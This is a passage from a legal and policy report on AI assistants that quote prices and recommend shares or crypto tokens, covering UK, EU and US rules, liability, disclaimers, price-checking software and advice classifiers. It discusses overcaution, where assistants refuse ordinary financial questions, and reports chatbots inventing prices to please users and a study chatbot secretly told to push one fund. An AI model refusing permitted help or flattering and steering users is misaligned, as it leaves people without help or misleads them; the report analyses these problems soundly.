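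That person may still be issuing a financial promotion. Section 21 has covered transferable, interchangeable tokens since October 2023, so answers 4 and 5 carry a risk in the UK that they don't carry in the United States. "Put £4,000 of it into ZED" is an inducement as well as a recommendation, so the provider could fall outside the licensing rules for advice and still break the promotion rules. UK law is stricter about urging the public to buy ZED than about telling one person how much to buy, though a court could apply the promotion rules to both.

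The existing UK market abuse rules don't cover ordinary tokens. Prosecutors can already use general fraud law, but they have to prove dishonesty, so it doesn't cover honest or careless mistakes. From October 2027 a separate market abuse regime will ban insider dealing, unlawful disclosure of inside information, and manipulation. It will cover tokens that trade on an authorised UK platform, or that someone has applied to have traded on one. The platforms will be responsible for much of the work of detecting abuse.

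Arranging deals is likely to matter more to AI companies than giving advice. An assistant will not need a crypto licence to recommend ZED, but one that places the order may be arranging a deal under the new regulations. The FCA already draws a similar distinction for shares.

### There is no official price

Laws on false prices assume that a true price exists. The exchange publishes Norvale's trades and official closing price. ZED may trade on a dozen exchanges and in several pools at once, each with its own price, and no authority decides which price is official. Price websites publish averages, but they choose their own sources and methods.

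Those choices can make a large difference. In January 2018 CoinMarketCap, a popular price website, removed several South Korean exchanges from its averages because tokens cost far more there than elsewhere. Its displayed prices dropped at once, and many traders thought the market was crashing, although nothing had happened on the exchanges themselves.

Suppose answer 1 says that ZED is trading at 4.2p when it last traded at 3.1p on the largest exchange. If a small exchange in another country recorded a trade at 4.2p, the provider can argue that the statement was true. A regulator could reply that a price is misleading if the user can't trade at it. This dispute would be much easier to settle if ZED were a share.

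### How a small purchase moves a small pool

Many new tokens trade mainly in automated liquidity pools. A pool is a program that holds two assets and swaps one for the other at a price set by a formula, so it doesn't need to find a seller for each buyer. In the most common design, the product of the two quantities must stay the same after each trade, ignoring fees. The price of a token is the amount of money in the pool divided by the number of tokens in it.

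The numbers in this example are invented. A pool holds 1,000,000 ZED and £31,000 in a pound stablecoin, so ZED costs 3.1p. The user follows the ZED version of answer 3 and spends £4,000. The pool now holds £35,000 and must hold 885,714 ZED to keep the product of the two balances at 31 billion. The user receives the other 114,286 ZED, at an average of 3.5p each. The price for the next buyer is £35,000 divided by 885,714, or about 3.95p.

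| | Money in the pool | ZED in the pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £31,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.1p |
| After one purchase of £4,000 | £35,000 | 885,714 | 3.95p |
| After ten purchases of £4,000 | £71,000 | 436,620 | 16.3p |

One saver's £4,000 purchase has raised the price by 27%. If a billion ZED exist, websites will now show the token's total market value as £39.5 million instead of £31 million. The saver's holding appears to be worth £4,516, but if they sold it all straight away, the price would fall back as they sold, and they would get £4,000, less fees.

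Ten people who follow the same advice raise the price more than fivefold. The first can then sell for £14,729, a profit of £10,729. The tenth paid an average of 15.3p per token and, after the first has sold, could get back only about £2,540 of their £4,000. This can happen without any of them intending manipulation. In practice, if ZED was cheaper elsewhere, traders would soon bring the price down, but a new token may have no other market.

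Unlike a private reply about oil, a single reply about ZED could move the price, so the CFTC could prove that part of Rule 180.1 more easily. A purchase of about £5,100 would raise ZED's price to 4.2p, making the false price in answer 1 true, at least until somebody sold.

### Names, issuers and trading hours

An exchange gives each share a ticker that no other share on that exchange uses. But anyone can create a crypto token called ZED, so hundreds of tokens may share that name. The contract address is the reliable identifier. On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, it is a 42-character string that locates the token's program. An assistant that looks up "ZED" by name may report the price of a different token than the one the user meant. If it copies an address from a scam website, it may send the user to a worthless imitation.

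The second mistake is more dangerous, and the law covers it less well. Article 91 might apply to false statements about the real ZED, which a licensed platform lists, but the imitation probably trades only in a pool, so a regulator would have to argue that the reply was about the listed token. The person who created the imitation has committed fraud in all three jurisdictions but may never be found.

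Anonymity also makes the touting rules harder to enforce. Section 17(b) depends on who paid, and a regulator can't easily show that a payment came from ZED's issuer if nobody knows who the issuer is. The payment itself may be publicly visible on a blockchain. Investigators can see that one wallet sent a million ZED to another on 3 June, but they need records from an exchange or a provider to identify the wallets' owners.

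Tokens also trade all day, every day. They have no official close, so "yesterday's close" means the price at whatever time a website has picked, often midnight UTC. A crypto exchange can suspend trading in a token on its own platform, but nobody can suspend it everywhere. By contrast, when false news sent United Airlines' shares down in 2008, Nasdaq halted trading until the company's denial had spread. If, at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, an assistant repeats a false report that hackers have drained ZED's reserves, the price may collapse before anyone at the provider or the regulator can respond.

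### The sample answers applied to ZED

The table assumes that ZED is an interchangeable token, that a licensed platform in the EU lists it, and that its issuer has made no promises that would bring it under US securities law. It also assumes that answer 1 is an honest mistake.

| Answer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ZED is trading at 4.2p (the last price was 3.1p) | CFTC Rule 180.1 covers false price reports, but not honest mistakes | Article 91 could apply if the error was widespread and the provider ought to have known | No market abuse rule until October 2027; after that, only if a UK platform lists ZED |
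| 3. You have £8,000, so put £4,000 of it into ZED | No licence needed | Advice under MiCA; the provider would argue that advising isn't its business | No licence needed for the advice, but it may be an unapproved promotion |
| 4. ZED is about to soar. Buy now. | No rule against unpaid hype without fraud | Not personalised, so no licence needed; article 91 could apply if the provider ought to have known the claim was misleading | A real risk of being an unapproved promotion |
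| 5. The same words, paid for by ZED's issuer | Section 17(b) doesn't apply; the FTC could treat the reply as deceptive advertising | Hidden advertising; possibly manipulation too, if the provider took its fee in ZED and sold after the price rose | Probably an unapproved promotion, and hidden advertising |

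## Who bears the loss: disclaimers, free-speech defences and compensation

Suppose the user follows answer 3 and puts £4,000 into Norvale at 310p a share. A year later the shares trade at 155p and the holding is worth £2,000. Whether the user can recover any of the loss depends mostly on who ran the software that recommended the shares.

### If a licensed firm gave the advice

In the UK, the user would first complain to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. The user could then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable. If it awards compensation and the user accepts the decision, the firm has to pay.

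The Ombudsman would ask whether the recommendation suited this customer when the firm made it, so a later fall in the share price wouldn't by itself prove that the advice was bad. The firm behind answer 3 never checked whether its recommendation was suitable. Compensation usually aims to put customers where suitable advice would have left them. If suitable advice would have kept the £4,000 in a savings account paying 4%, the user would now have £4,160, so the firm would owe £2,160.

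If the firm had failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme could pay up to £85,000. The user could also sue for breach of the FCA's suitability rules, but the Consumer Duty gives customers no right to sue.

American customers have no equivalent of the Ombudsman. A broker's customer can take the firm to arbitration run by FINRA, where a single arbitrator usually decides claims of up to $50,000 from the documents. Many investment advisers' contracts require arbitration through a private company. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces cash and shares that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover losses from bad advice.

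### If a general-purpose assistant gave it

The Ombudsman said in its response to the Mills Review that "advice" from AI platforms and other unregulated sources falls outside its remit, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026). People seeking compensation for losses from such advice therefore have to go to court, where every available claim has a serious weakness.

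A paying subscriber in the UK has a contract with the provider. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the provider must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. To win a claim, the user would have to show that the provider had been careless, perhaps by never testing how its assistant responds to people who ask what to buy. One bad reply wouldn't be enough to prove carelessness. A free user has a weaker claim because it is less clear that the provider owes them the same duty.

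A claim for negligent misstatement doesn't require a contract. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. But the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility", so the claim failed. Disclaimers don't always work. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the same court refused to let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house. The surveyor knew that the buyer would probably rely on the report, and buyers like her could rarely afford a second one. A chatbot user can check a share tip for much less than the price of a survey.

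American courts have been reluctant to compensate investors who relied on published information. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to a computerised news service lost money after reading a report that didn't say its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court dismissed the claim because the subscriber had no closer relationship with Dow Jones than a newspaper reader would. That reasoning would protect a provider well for answers 1 and 2, but it fits answer 3 less well because the assistant wrote that reply for one person, based on their savings.

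Product liability is the least promising claim. It mainly compensates people for injury and property damage, and American courts usually refuse to extend it to purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but also excludes purely financial losses.

### If the provider should have had a licence

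In the United States, a client can cancel a contract that breaks the Investment Advisers Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that this allows clients to recover fees, not investment losses. Even if a court decided that a chatbot provider was an unregistered adviser, users might recover only their subscription fees.

UK law goes further and may make an authorised broker pay. Under section 27 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, a customer can undo an agreement with an authorised firm if it resulted from advice that another company gave without the required authorisation. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let Russell Adams undo his contract with the authorised pension company that had held his investment, because an unauthorised Spanish company had persuaded him to move his pension into storage units.

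If answer 3 were regulated advice, the user could try the same argument against the broker that sold them the Norvale shares. A court can still enforce the agreement if that is fair, and it considers whether the authorised firm knew about the breach. The pension company in *Adams* had accepted many customers from the Spanish broker. The firm running an ordinary trading app doesn't know that a customer has just been talking to ChatGPT, so it would have a much better defence. The argument fails if the FCA is right that these users aren't receiving regulated advice.

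### What courts have said about chatbots' statements

The best-known decision in a customer's favour is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible even though its website gave the correct rule elsewhere. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

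*Moffatt* comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it binds no other court. Its reasoning should apply well to a bank or broker whose chatbot misstates the firm's own fees. It is less useful against OpenAI or Anthropic, because an assistant's provider has no special knowledge of Norvale, whereas Air Canada was describing its own fares to a customer who had good reason to think it knew them.

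*Walters v. OpenAI*, the 2025 defamation case in Georgia, was more favourable to providers. The journalist had received warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he didn't believe its reply about Walters. The court treated those facts as reasons why the reply wasn't defamatory, and it found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. A provider sued over answer 3 could also cite its warnings, but the user believed that answer and spent £4,000 because of it.

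The Hamburg regional court in Germany was stricter in September 2025. Grok had falsely posted on X that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued an interim order against the company. Norvale might seek a similar order to stop an assistant from repeating a falsehood about it. Such an order wouldn't be enough for an investor who wants compensation, because it doesn't establish that the AI company owed a duty to people who believed the statement.

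In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The ruling could matter greatly to people whom chatbots physically harm, but product liability's limits on financial losses would still be an obstacle to a claim about Norvale.

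### What providers' terms say

In their 2025 consumer terms, providers all told users to check the assistant's answers. OpenAI said users shouldn't treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and Google told them not to rely on its services for financial advice. Anthropic had the strictest term, which prohibited users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities, so a user who followed answer 3 would be the one in breach of contract. That prohibition is awkward for a company whose assistant can also read a user's investment accounts.

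OpenAI's American terms limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. In Britain, courts can refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, and a business that supplies a service carelessly can't limit its liability to less than the price.

Licensed firms have much less freedom to write terms like these. The Investment Advisers Act voids any term that makes a client waive the Act's protections. In 2022 the SEC fined Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over contracts in which the firm disclaimed liability except for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The SEC considered the contracts misleading even though they said clients might have other legal rights, because ordinary clients might still think they had no claim and not pursue one.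 The FCA also bans authorised firms from excluding their duties under its rules.

Many users of general-purpose assistants expect compensation that doesn't exist, so a disclaimer that would mislead a licensed firm's client could be accurate and useful in ChatGPT.

### Whether warnings change what people do

The most relevant experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), used real money. People chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first was better for purchases of up to 66 units, and the second for larger ones. With 45 units, for example, the first left 39.13 units after fees, ignoring growth, and the second left 37.83.

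Some participants received no advice. Others talked to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to promote a randomly chosen fund. A third group talked to the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice of fund. A fourth group got advice from other participants, who earned a commission for steering them to a particular fund.

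| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot's advice strongly shifted choices towards either the better or the worse fund, and disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. But participants knew only that the bank might gain, not which fund it favoured, so they couldn't tell whether to distrust a particular recommendation. A more specific disclosure, such as "We earn more if you choose this fund", might work better.

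People who had received bad advice were also fairly satisfied with it. On a five-point scale, people gave the chatbot with no disclosed interest an average satisfaction rating of 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. According to Slaughter and May, the Ombudsman has received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, but that may be a poor measure of how good the advice is, because many people who lose money this way may never complain.

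Most research on general warnings comes from fields other than finance. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After answering, the students saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, in favour of the other diagnosis. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it didn't change how far they followed the advice.

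In a larger test, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they remained about as convinced that they were right. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect on that belief, though not a small one.

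In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, saw advice from a model, and answered again. A persistent disclaimer helped them judge when to follow the advice on logic questions, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Disclaimers and other interventions also tended to make people reject good advice along with bad.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested wording close to what many financial websites use: "This is general information, not financial advice." Neither the presence nor the position of the disclaimers significantly changed how influenced people said they were. With only 52 participants across three topics, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

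Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this kind of research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Warnings about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested them. For answer 3, that would mean telling the user that the assistant hadn't asked about their debts.

### What the FCA's disclaimers could achieve

In the FCA's October request, Rusu asked providers to help consumers "understand the limits" of what their models produce (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). She didn't say that disclaimers would stop people from following bad tips, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that they would.

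Disclaimers may work better at correcting the false belief that users can get compensation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a specific label can change what people think of a chatbot even when it doesn't change what they decide. Most people could understand a warning such as "If you lose money, you can't take this to the Financial Ombudsman." None of these experiments tested such a warning, so the FCA should test one before relying on it.

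A vague warning could do harm. In April 2026 the Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, published a review of risk warnings. According to Slaughter and May, the review found that people widely misunderstand and often ignore phrases such as "capital at risk", and that the warnings put some people off sensible long-term investing. If every chatbot answer about money carried the same warning, users would probably soon stop reading it.

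The FCA is also asking for warnings, which providers have cut back in answers about health. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports a study in which only 1% of 2025 models' replies to health questions included a warning that the model wasn't qualified to give medical guidance.

### The First Amendment defence

In the United States, a provider could argue that requiring it to register before its assistant discusses shares violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require permission to speak.

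The Supreme Court avoided this question in *Lowe* by relying on the publisher exclusion, but three justices addressed it. Justice White, writing for them, thought that Lowe was an investment adviser under the Act but that banning his newsletters was unconstitutional. He distinguished publishing from practising a profession. A professional, he wrote, "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs. In his view, the government may license people who do that, but not people who offer the same opinions to the public.

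White's opinion isn't binding, but a federal judge in Washington adopted its reasoning in *Taucher v. Born* (1999). The plaintiffs sold books, newsletters and software about commodity trading and had no personal involvement in their customers' affairs. The judge held that the CFTC couldn't constitutionally make them register as commodity trading advisors.

A year later, the Second Circuit reached a different result in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that told customers when to buy and sell futures, and advertised it as a system to follow mechanically. The court held that the CFTC could require the defendants to register, because the program's instructions were more like commands to a machine than speech to a reader. It left open whether the result would differ for a customer who used the program to study markets. The court also held that the First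 Amendment didn't protect the defendants' false claims about past profits.

White's test depends on the relationship between speaker and customer, while *Vartuli* depends on what the customer does with the words. Answer 2 has a good claim to protection under both, since it is an impersonal forecast that the user can consider or ignore. Answer 3 has a weak claim under White's test because it tells one person what to do with their own savings. Its claim is stronger under *Vartuli* if the user thinks about the advice before acting. An agent that sends its own buy orders to a broker would have a weak claim under both.

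Later cases have complicated White's distinction. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, but accepted that governments can regulate professional conduct that involves speech. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a charity wanted nonlawyers to give free legal advice to New Yorkers facing debt lawsuits. The Second Circuit agreed that the state's licensing rules restricted speech, but applied a test more lenient to the state than the charity wanted and set aside an order that had protected the charity. By analogy, a licensing rule for personal investment advice would have a good chance of surviving in that court, even if the advice was free.

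Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The judge in *Garcia* said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that it was, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. A higher court might well disagree, because people choose a model's training and instructions, and users read the results much as they read other text.

### Section 230 and text the model writes

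Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. An investor who loses money on a Reddit user's share tip therefore generally can't sue Reddit. The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its section 230 immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A language model seems to do more than contribute, because it writes the content itself. During arguments in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI goes beyond selecting other people's material when it generates content, and that such content might not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have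 said that it doesn't cover what a generative model produces.

The provider could respond that everything a model writes derives from other people's text. Courts have protected some automated processing, as in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), where Google's search results joined parts of a legal document in a way that seemed to accuse a man of a crime. But all the words in those results came from the document.

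An assistant might get the same protection if it accurately quoted a blogger who recommended Norvale. Answer 3 is different, because the model used what the user had said to produce its own recommendation to put £4,000 of their £8,000 into the shares. The provider would struggle to name anyone else who had supplied it. OpenAI didn't rely on section 230 in *Walters*, and neither did Character Technologies in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

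## Controls an assistant can carry

An assistant is less likely to quote a false price if the language model never writes the number. Software around the model can fetch the price, check it and insert it into the reply. Advice is harder to control because the software has nothing to look up and must instead detect when a conversation has turned into a recommendation.

### Prices with a source and a time

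The software first has to work out which investment the user means. The name "Norvale" isn't enough if the company has two classes of shares or is listed in both London and New York. An ISIN, a 12-character code, identifies the security, and the exchange and currency identify the price. London quotes most shares in pence, so a program that reads "310" as pounds is wrong by a factor of 100. For a crypto token, the software needs the blockchain and the contract address.

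The assistant then requests the price from a feed the provider has licensed from an exchange or data company. A web search is a poor substitute because it may find an old page or a planted one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids seeding websites with misleading content to influence AI systems' answers, but it binds only users of Anthropic's products. The provider also shouldn't let the model decide whether to look up a price, since the OpenAI models Ross and Lo tested never used an optional search tool.

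Next, the software checks the quote's age. A provider might reject anything more than 20 minutes old while the market is open and accept the last closing price at other times. Finally, the software compares every price in the draft reply, and the company name given with it, with the feed's record. The automatic check in Rajpurohit and colleagues' prototype ignored the company name.

Under these rules, answer 1 could no longer say that Norvale is trading at 420p. If the shares trade in London, it would take one of these forms:

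| What the feed returns | The new answer 1 |
|---|---|
| A trade at 310p, 15 minutes ago | Norvale's ordinary shares traded at 310p on the London Stock Exchange at 2:15 pm today. This price is 15 minutes old. |
| No trades since Tuesday | Norvale last traded on Tuesday, at 310p on the London Stock Exchange. |
| Two securities with that name | Do you mean Norvale's ordinary shares or its preference shares? |
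| Nothing | I can't find a current price for Norvale. Your broker's app should show one. |

The last reply is the hardest to get from a model, because it can always produce a plausible number. Katanich's *Personal finance and AI* quotes Gaby Diamant, who runs the investment research company BridgeWise, as saying that a chatbot is most likely to make things up about little-known companies because it "will try to please you". BridgeWise sells a competing service, but her explanation is consistent with how models work. The software should therefore block any price that has no matching record.

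There is little direct evidence on price feeds, though it is encouraging that the small model copied ten live quotes without an error. Official documents seem to help with harder questions. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk gave each company's regulatory filings from the previous month to ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek, the assistants' forecasts became more accurate.

A provider that kept records of these checks could also answer a European regulator who said it ought to have known a price was false. The checks wouldn't stop answer 2, because no feed contains next spring's price, or answer 3, which doesn't quote a price.

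### How software recognises advice

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. A simple one might search each message for phrases such as "you should buy". It would miss "Yes, about half of it", which is advice if the user has just asked whether to put their savings into Norvale. It might also block a harmless explanation of why brokers tell people "you should buy funds".

A better classifier reads the whole conversation. It can be a second language model that receives a written definition of advice and estimates the probability that the conversation meets it. Above a set threshold, the software blocks or rewrites the reply.

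Li, Williams and colleagues at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, tested this approach in *Between the Lines* (2026). They wanted to catch two patterns. In a sequential conversation, the user's questions become steadily more direct until the assistant recommends something. In a contextual conversation, every message looks harmless, and a reader can see the advice only by reading the messages together.

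Few real conversations are reliably labelled, because labelling takes legal expertise. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write most of theirs, varying the user's knowledge, the product, the tone and how cautious the assistant was. They produced 300 conversations for each combination of pattern and label, half with five turns and half with ten. About a sixth of the data came from a harder exercise in which one model tried to coax advice out of another. A language model also decided which conversations contained advice.

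The researchers used 80% of the conversations for testing. The judging model received the definition alone, with six random examples, or with the six examples most similar to the conversation being judged. The table shows recall, the percentage of conversations labelled as investment advice that the judging model caught.

| Type of conversation | Definition only | Six random examples | Six similar examples |
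|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 5 turns | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Sequential, 10 turns | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| Contextual, 5 turns | 54% | 63% | 83% |
| Contextual, 10 turns | 42% | 75% | 84% |

With only a definition, the judge missed more than half of the long contextual conversations. Giving it similar examples doubled its recall on those conversations, but random examples worked better for sequential ones. Li and colleagues think some of the similar examples were misleading because the samples were deliberately difficult. Recall was between 86% and 99% on a second set that covered financial advice more broadly.

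The judge was often confident about contextual conversations even when it was wrong. This is a problem for the paper's proposed review system, in which experts check the 10% of cases where the judge is least certain, and labels are accepted automatically when its confidence is above 0.9. A confident mistake would therefore bypass the experts and could become an example that the judge later learns from.

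A more basic problem with the recall figures is that the labels may not match the law. For contextual conversations, the researchers instructed the model to give only factual information and no explicit advice. In one published example, the assistant answers general questions about bond yields, risk and diversification without naming a bond. A British or European lawyer would probably not call that investment advice, so some of the judge's "misses" may have been correct. The judge also had to fail any conversation in which the user sought advice, even if the assistant refused to give it. Li and colleagues say their categories aren't a legal definition.

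They report no false alarm rate either, and false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations about money contain advice. A classifier with 84% recall catches 84 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it stops 495 harmless conversations, and about six in seven of its alarms are false.

### Three harmless questions

A conversation can turn into advice without an obvious recommendation. Suppose a user says they have £8,000 that they won't need for ten years, and asks whether it will lose value to inflation in a savings account. The assistant explains that it will if the interest rate is below inflation.

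The user then asks what kinds of shares suit people who can wait ten years. The assistant says many of them choose companies with growing sales and no debt. Finally, the user asks which local company best fits that description, and the assistant says Norvale has no debt and its sales grew fastest last year.

A classifier that reads one message at a time would probably pass all three replies. The first two name no company, and the third gives facts that anyone could look up. Together, they tell the user that their cash may be losing value, that people in their position buy a certain kind of share, and that Norvale is the best example of it. Under ESMA's test, a reasonable observer could well conclude that the assistant was presenting Norvale as suitable for this user. The replies could also count as advice under the FCA's guidance because of how the assistant selected the facts.

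The criteria came from the assistant's second reply, which would weaken any argument the provider could make that the assistant only applied the user's criteria, as a price comparison website does. The provider would have a stronger case if the assistant had listed every debt-free company with growing sales and left the choice to the user. A classifier therefore has to track who narrowed the options. It may only need to replace one name with a longer list, without ending the conversation.

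### What providers' own rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials or automate high-stakes financial actions without human review.

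An earlier version forbade the "provision" of such advice, which many people in late 2025 took to mean that ChatGPT would no longer discuss financial or legal questions. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* explained that the restriction wasn't new, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found similar warnings in older policies. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, rules like this one protect AI companies by shifting liability to users.

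The new wording is clearer, because someone who asks about their own savings isn't offering a tool to others. But customers still have to work out which advice needs a licence, which varies by country. The wording also restricts what OpenAI's customers may build but contains no commitment about ChatGPT's own replies. A start-up that used OpenAI's model to send people answer 3 might break the policy, even though ChatGPT could give the same answer without anyone breaking it.

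OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. On financial matters, a model should give people information without "definitive advice" that a licensed professional would be better placed to give, and should add a short disclaimer. In one example, a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme. In the approved reply, the model declines to give direct advice, says that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual stocks, and offers to set out the arguments for and against Acme. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model only declines and lists general considerations.

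The approved reply names no particular investment, so it would probably not count as advice in the UK or the EU, but it might in the United States or Australia.

A business that builds on OpenAI's models can override this rule, but a user can't. That makes sense for a licensed broker that wants its chatbot to make recommendations. An unlicensed business could override the rule too, though it would still have to follow the usage policies.

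Anthropic defines the restricted activity more precisely, as a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold specific investment products, or to allocate money among them. A qualified person, licensed if the law requires it, must review such a recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The recipient must also be told that AI produced it. General information about how investing works is exempt.

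Anthropic's definition closely resembles the EU's definition of a personal recommendation, and it includes digital assets. It therefore covers advice to put £4,000 into ZED, even where the law requires no licence to give it. Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, places the duty on customers. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* explained that its requirements for high-risk uses applied to output meant for consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

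For conversations with Claude itself, Anthropic has published an instruction to provide facts "rather than confident recommendations" on questions such as whether to make a trade, and to say that Claude isn't a financial advisor. The word "confident" leaves out hesitant recommendations, such as "I'd lean towards Norvale, but I'm not sure."

Google and xAI have had more general rules. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI banned deceptive claims of expertise in fields such as finance. It also banned automated financial decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights. In early 2025, xAI told its users to follow the regulations of any industry they worked in. These rules don't cover what Gemini or Grok should do when someone asks whether to buy a share.

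### Whether the models comply

Outside researchers found that older models often broke their makers' rules. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues wrote 20 test questions for each rule and had language models judge the replies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 74% or 79% of the time (the paper gives both figures). It scored lower on several important rules, including the one on regulated advice.

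OpenAI's own tests show some improvement. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, but gave no separate figure for financial advice. The test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to measure compliance with any one rule reliably. The prompts are also short, everyday conversations, so they are unlikely to catch advice that builds up over several replies.

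OpenAI may also have changed what it tests for. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* listed regulated advice among the harmful content the model should refuse to produce. The equivalent passage in OpenAI's *GPT-5*, which covers a later model, mentions hateful content and illicit advice but not regulated advice, though OpenAI may test for it elsewhere. The change would fit the Model Spec, which calls for a useful answer to the question about Acme and not just a refusal.

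### The cost of caution

Few people in the UK receive regulated advice, so most people wouldn't see a financial adviser if a chatbot refused to help. If an assistant refuses to discuss Norvale at all, the user may never hear that putting half their savings into one company is risky. Refusals could also withhold very good guidance, such as the fraud warnings that models gave in Powdthavee's study.

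The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be to do more good than harm. Correct advice from the chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund from 63.7% to 87.2%, while wrong advice cut that share to 34.4%. On those figures, the chatbot has to be right more than about 55% of the time, since (63.7 − 34.4) ÷ (87.2 − 34.4) is 0.555.

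An assistant can easily beat 55% on a fee comparison, because the answer is arithmetic. Nobody can calculate which share will do best next year. This is a reason to let assistants help freely with costs, debts and diversification, but to be much more careful about individual shares.

Good evidence supports that caution. The satisfaction ratings in the fund experiment suggest that people may not notice when an assistant has misled them, and the models Bakshi and colleagues tested relied heavily on a single answer about risk. Li and colleagues judged their classifier by recall because they consider missing advice worse than raising a false alarm. That priority is reasonable for an asset manager that answers to regulators, but less so for someone who can't afford an adviser.

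Refusals may send people to less careful tools, but nobody seems to have tracked what users do after a refusal. Demand for AI help with investing is strong. In an eToro survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, cited by Katanich, nearly one in five used AI tools to choose or adjust their investments. Users can easily switch to another chatbot, and some might turn to influencers. Others may not invest, which would be a good result for a person about to put half their savings into Norvale.

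Licensing law can also discourage providers from building assistants that ask clarifying questions, even though these questions can make the advice more reliable. Suitable advice depends on a user's debts and income, but a reply that uses those facts looks more like a personal recommendation, which a provider worried mainly about licensing may want to avoid.

As a middle course, an assistant can explain the consequences of a decision without recommending one. Answer 3 could become: "If you put £4,000 into Norvale and its price halved, you'd lose £2,000, a quarter of your savings. A fund that holds hundreds of companies depends much less on any one of them. Could you manage without this money for several years?" A strict regulator might still read this as advice against buying Norvale, but it would be hard to argue that the user would be better off with the original answer 3 or no reply.
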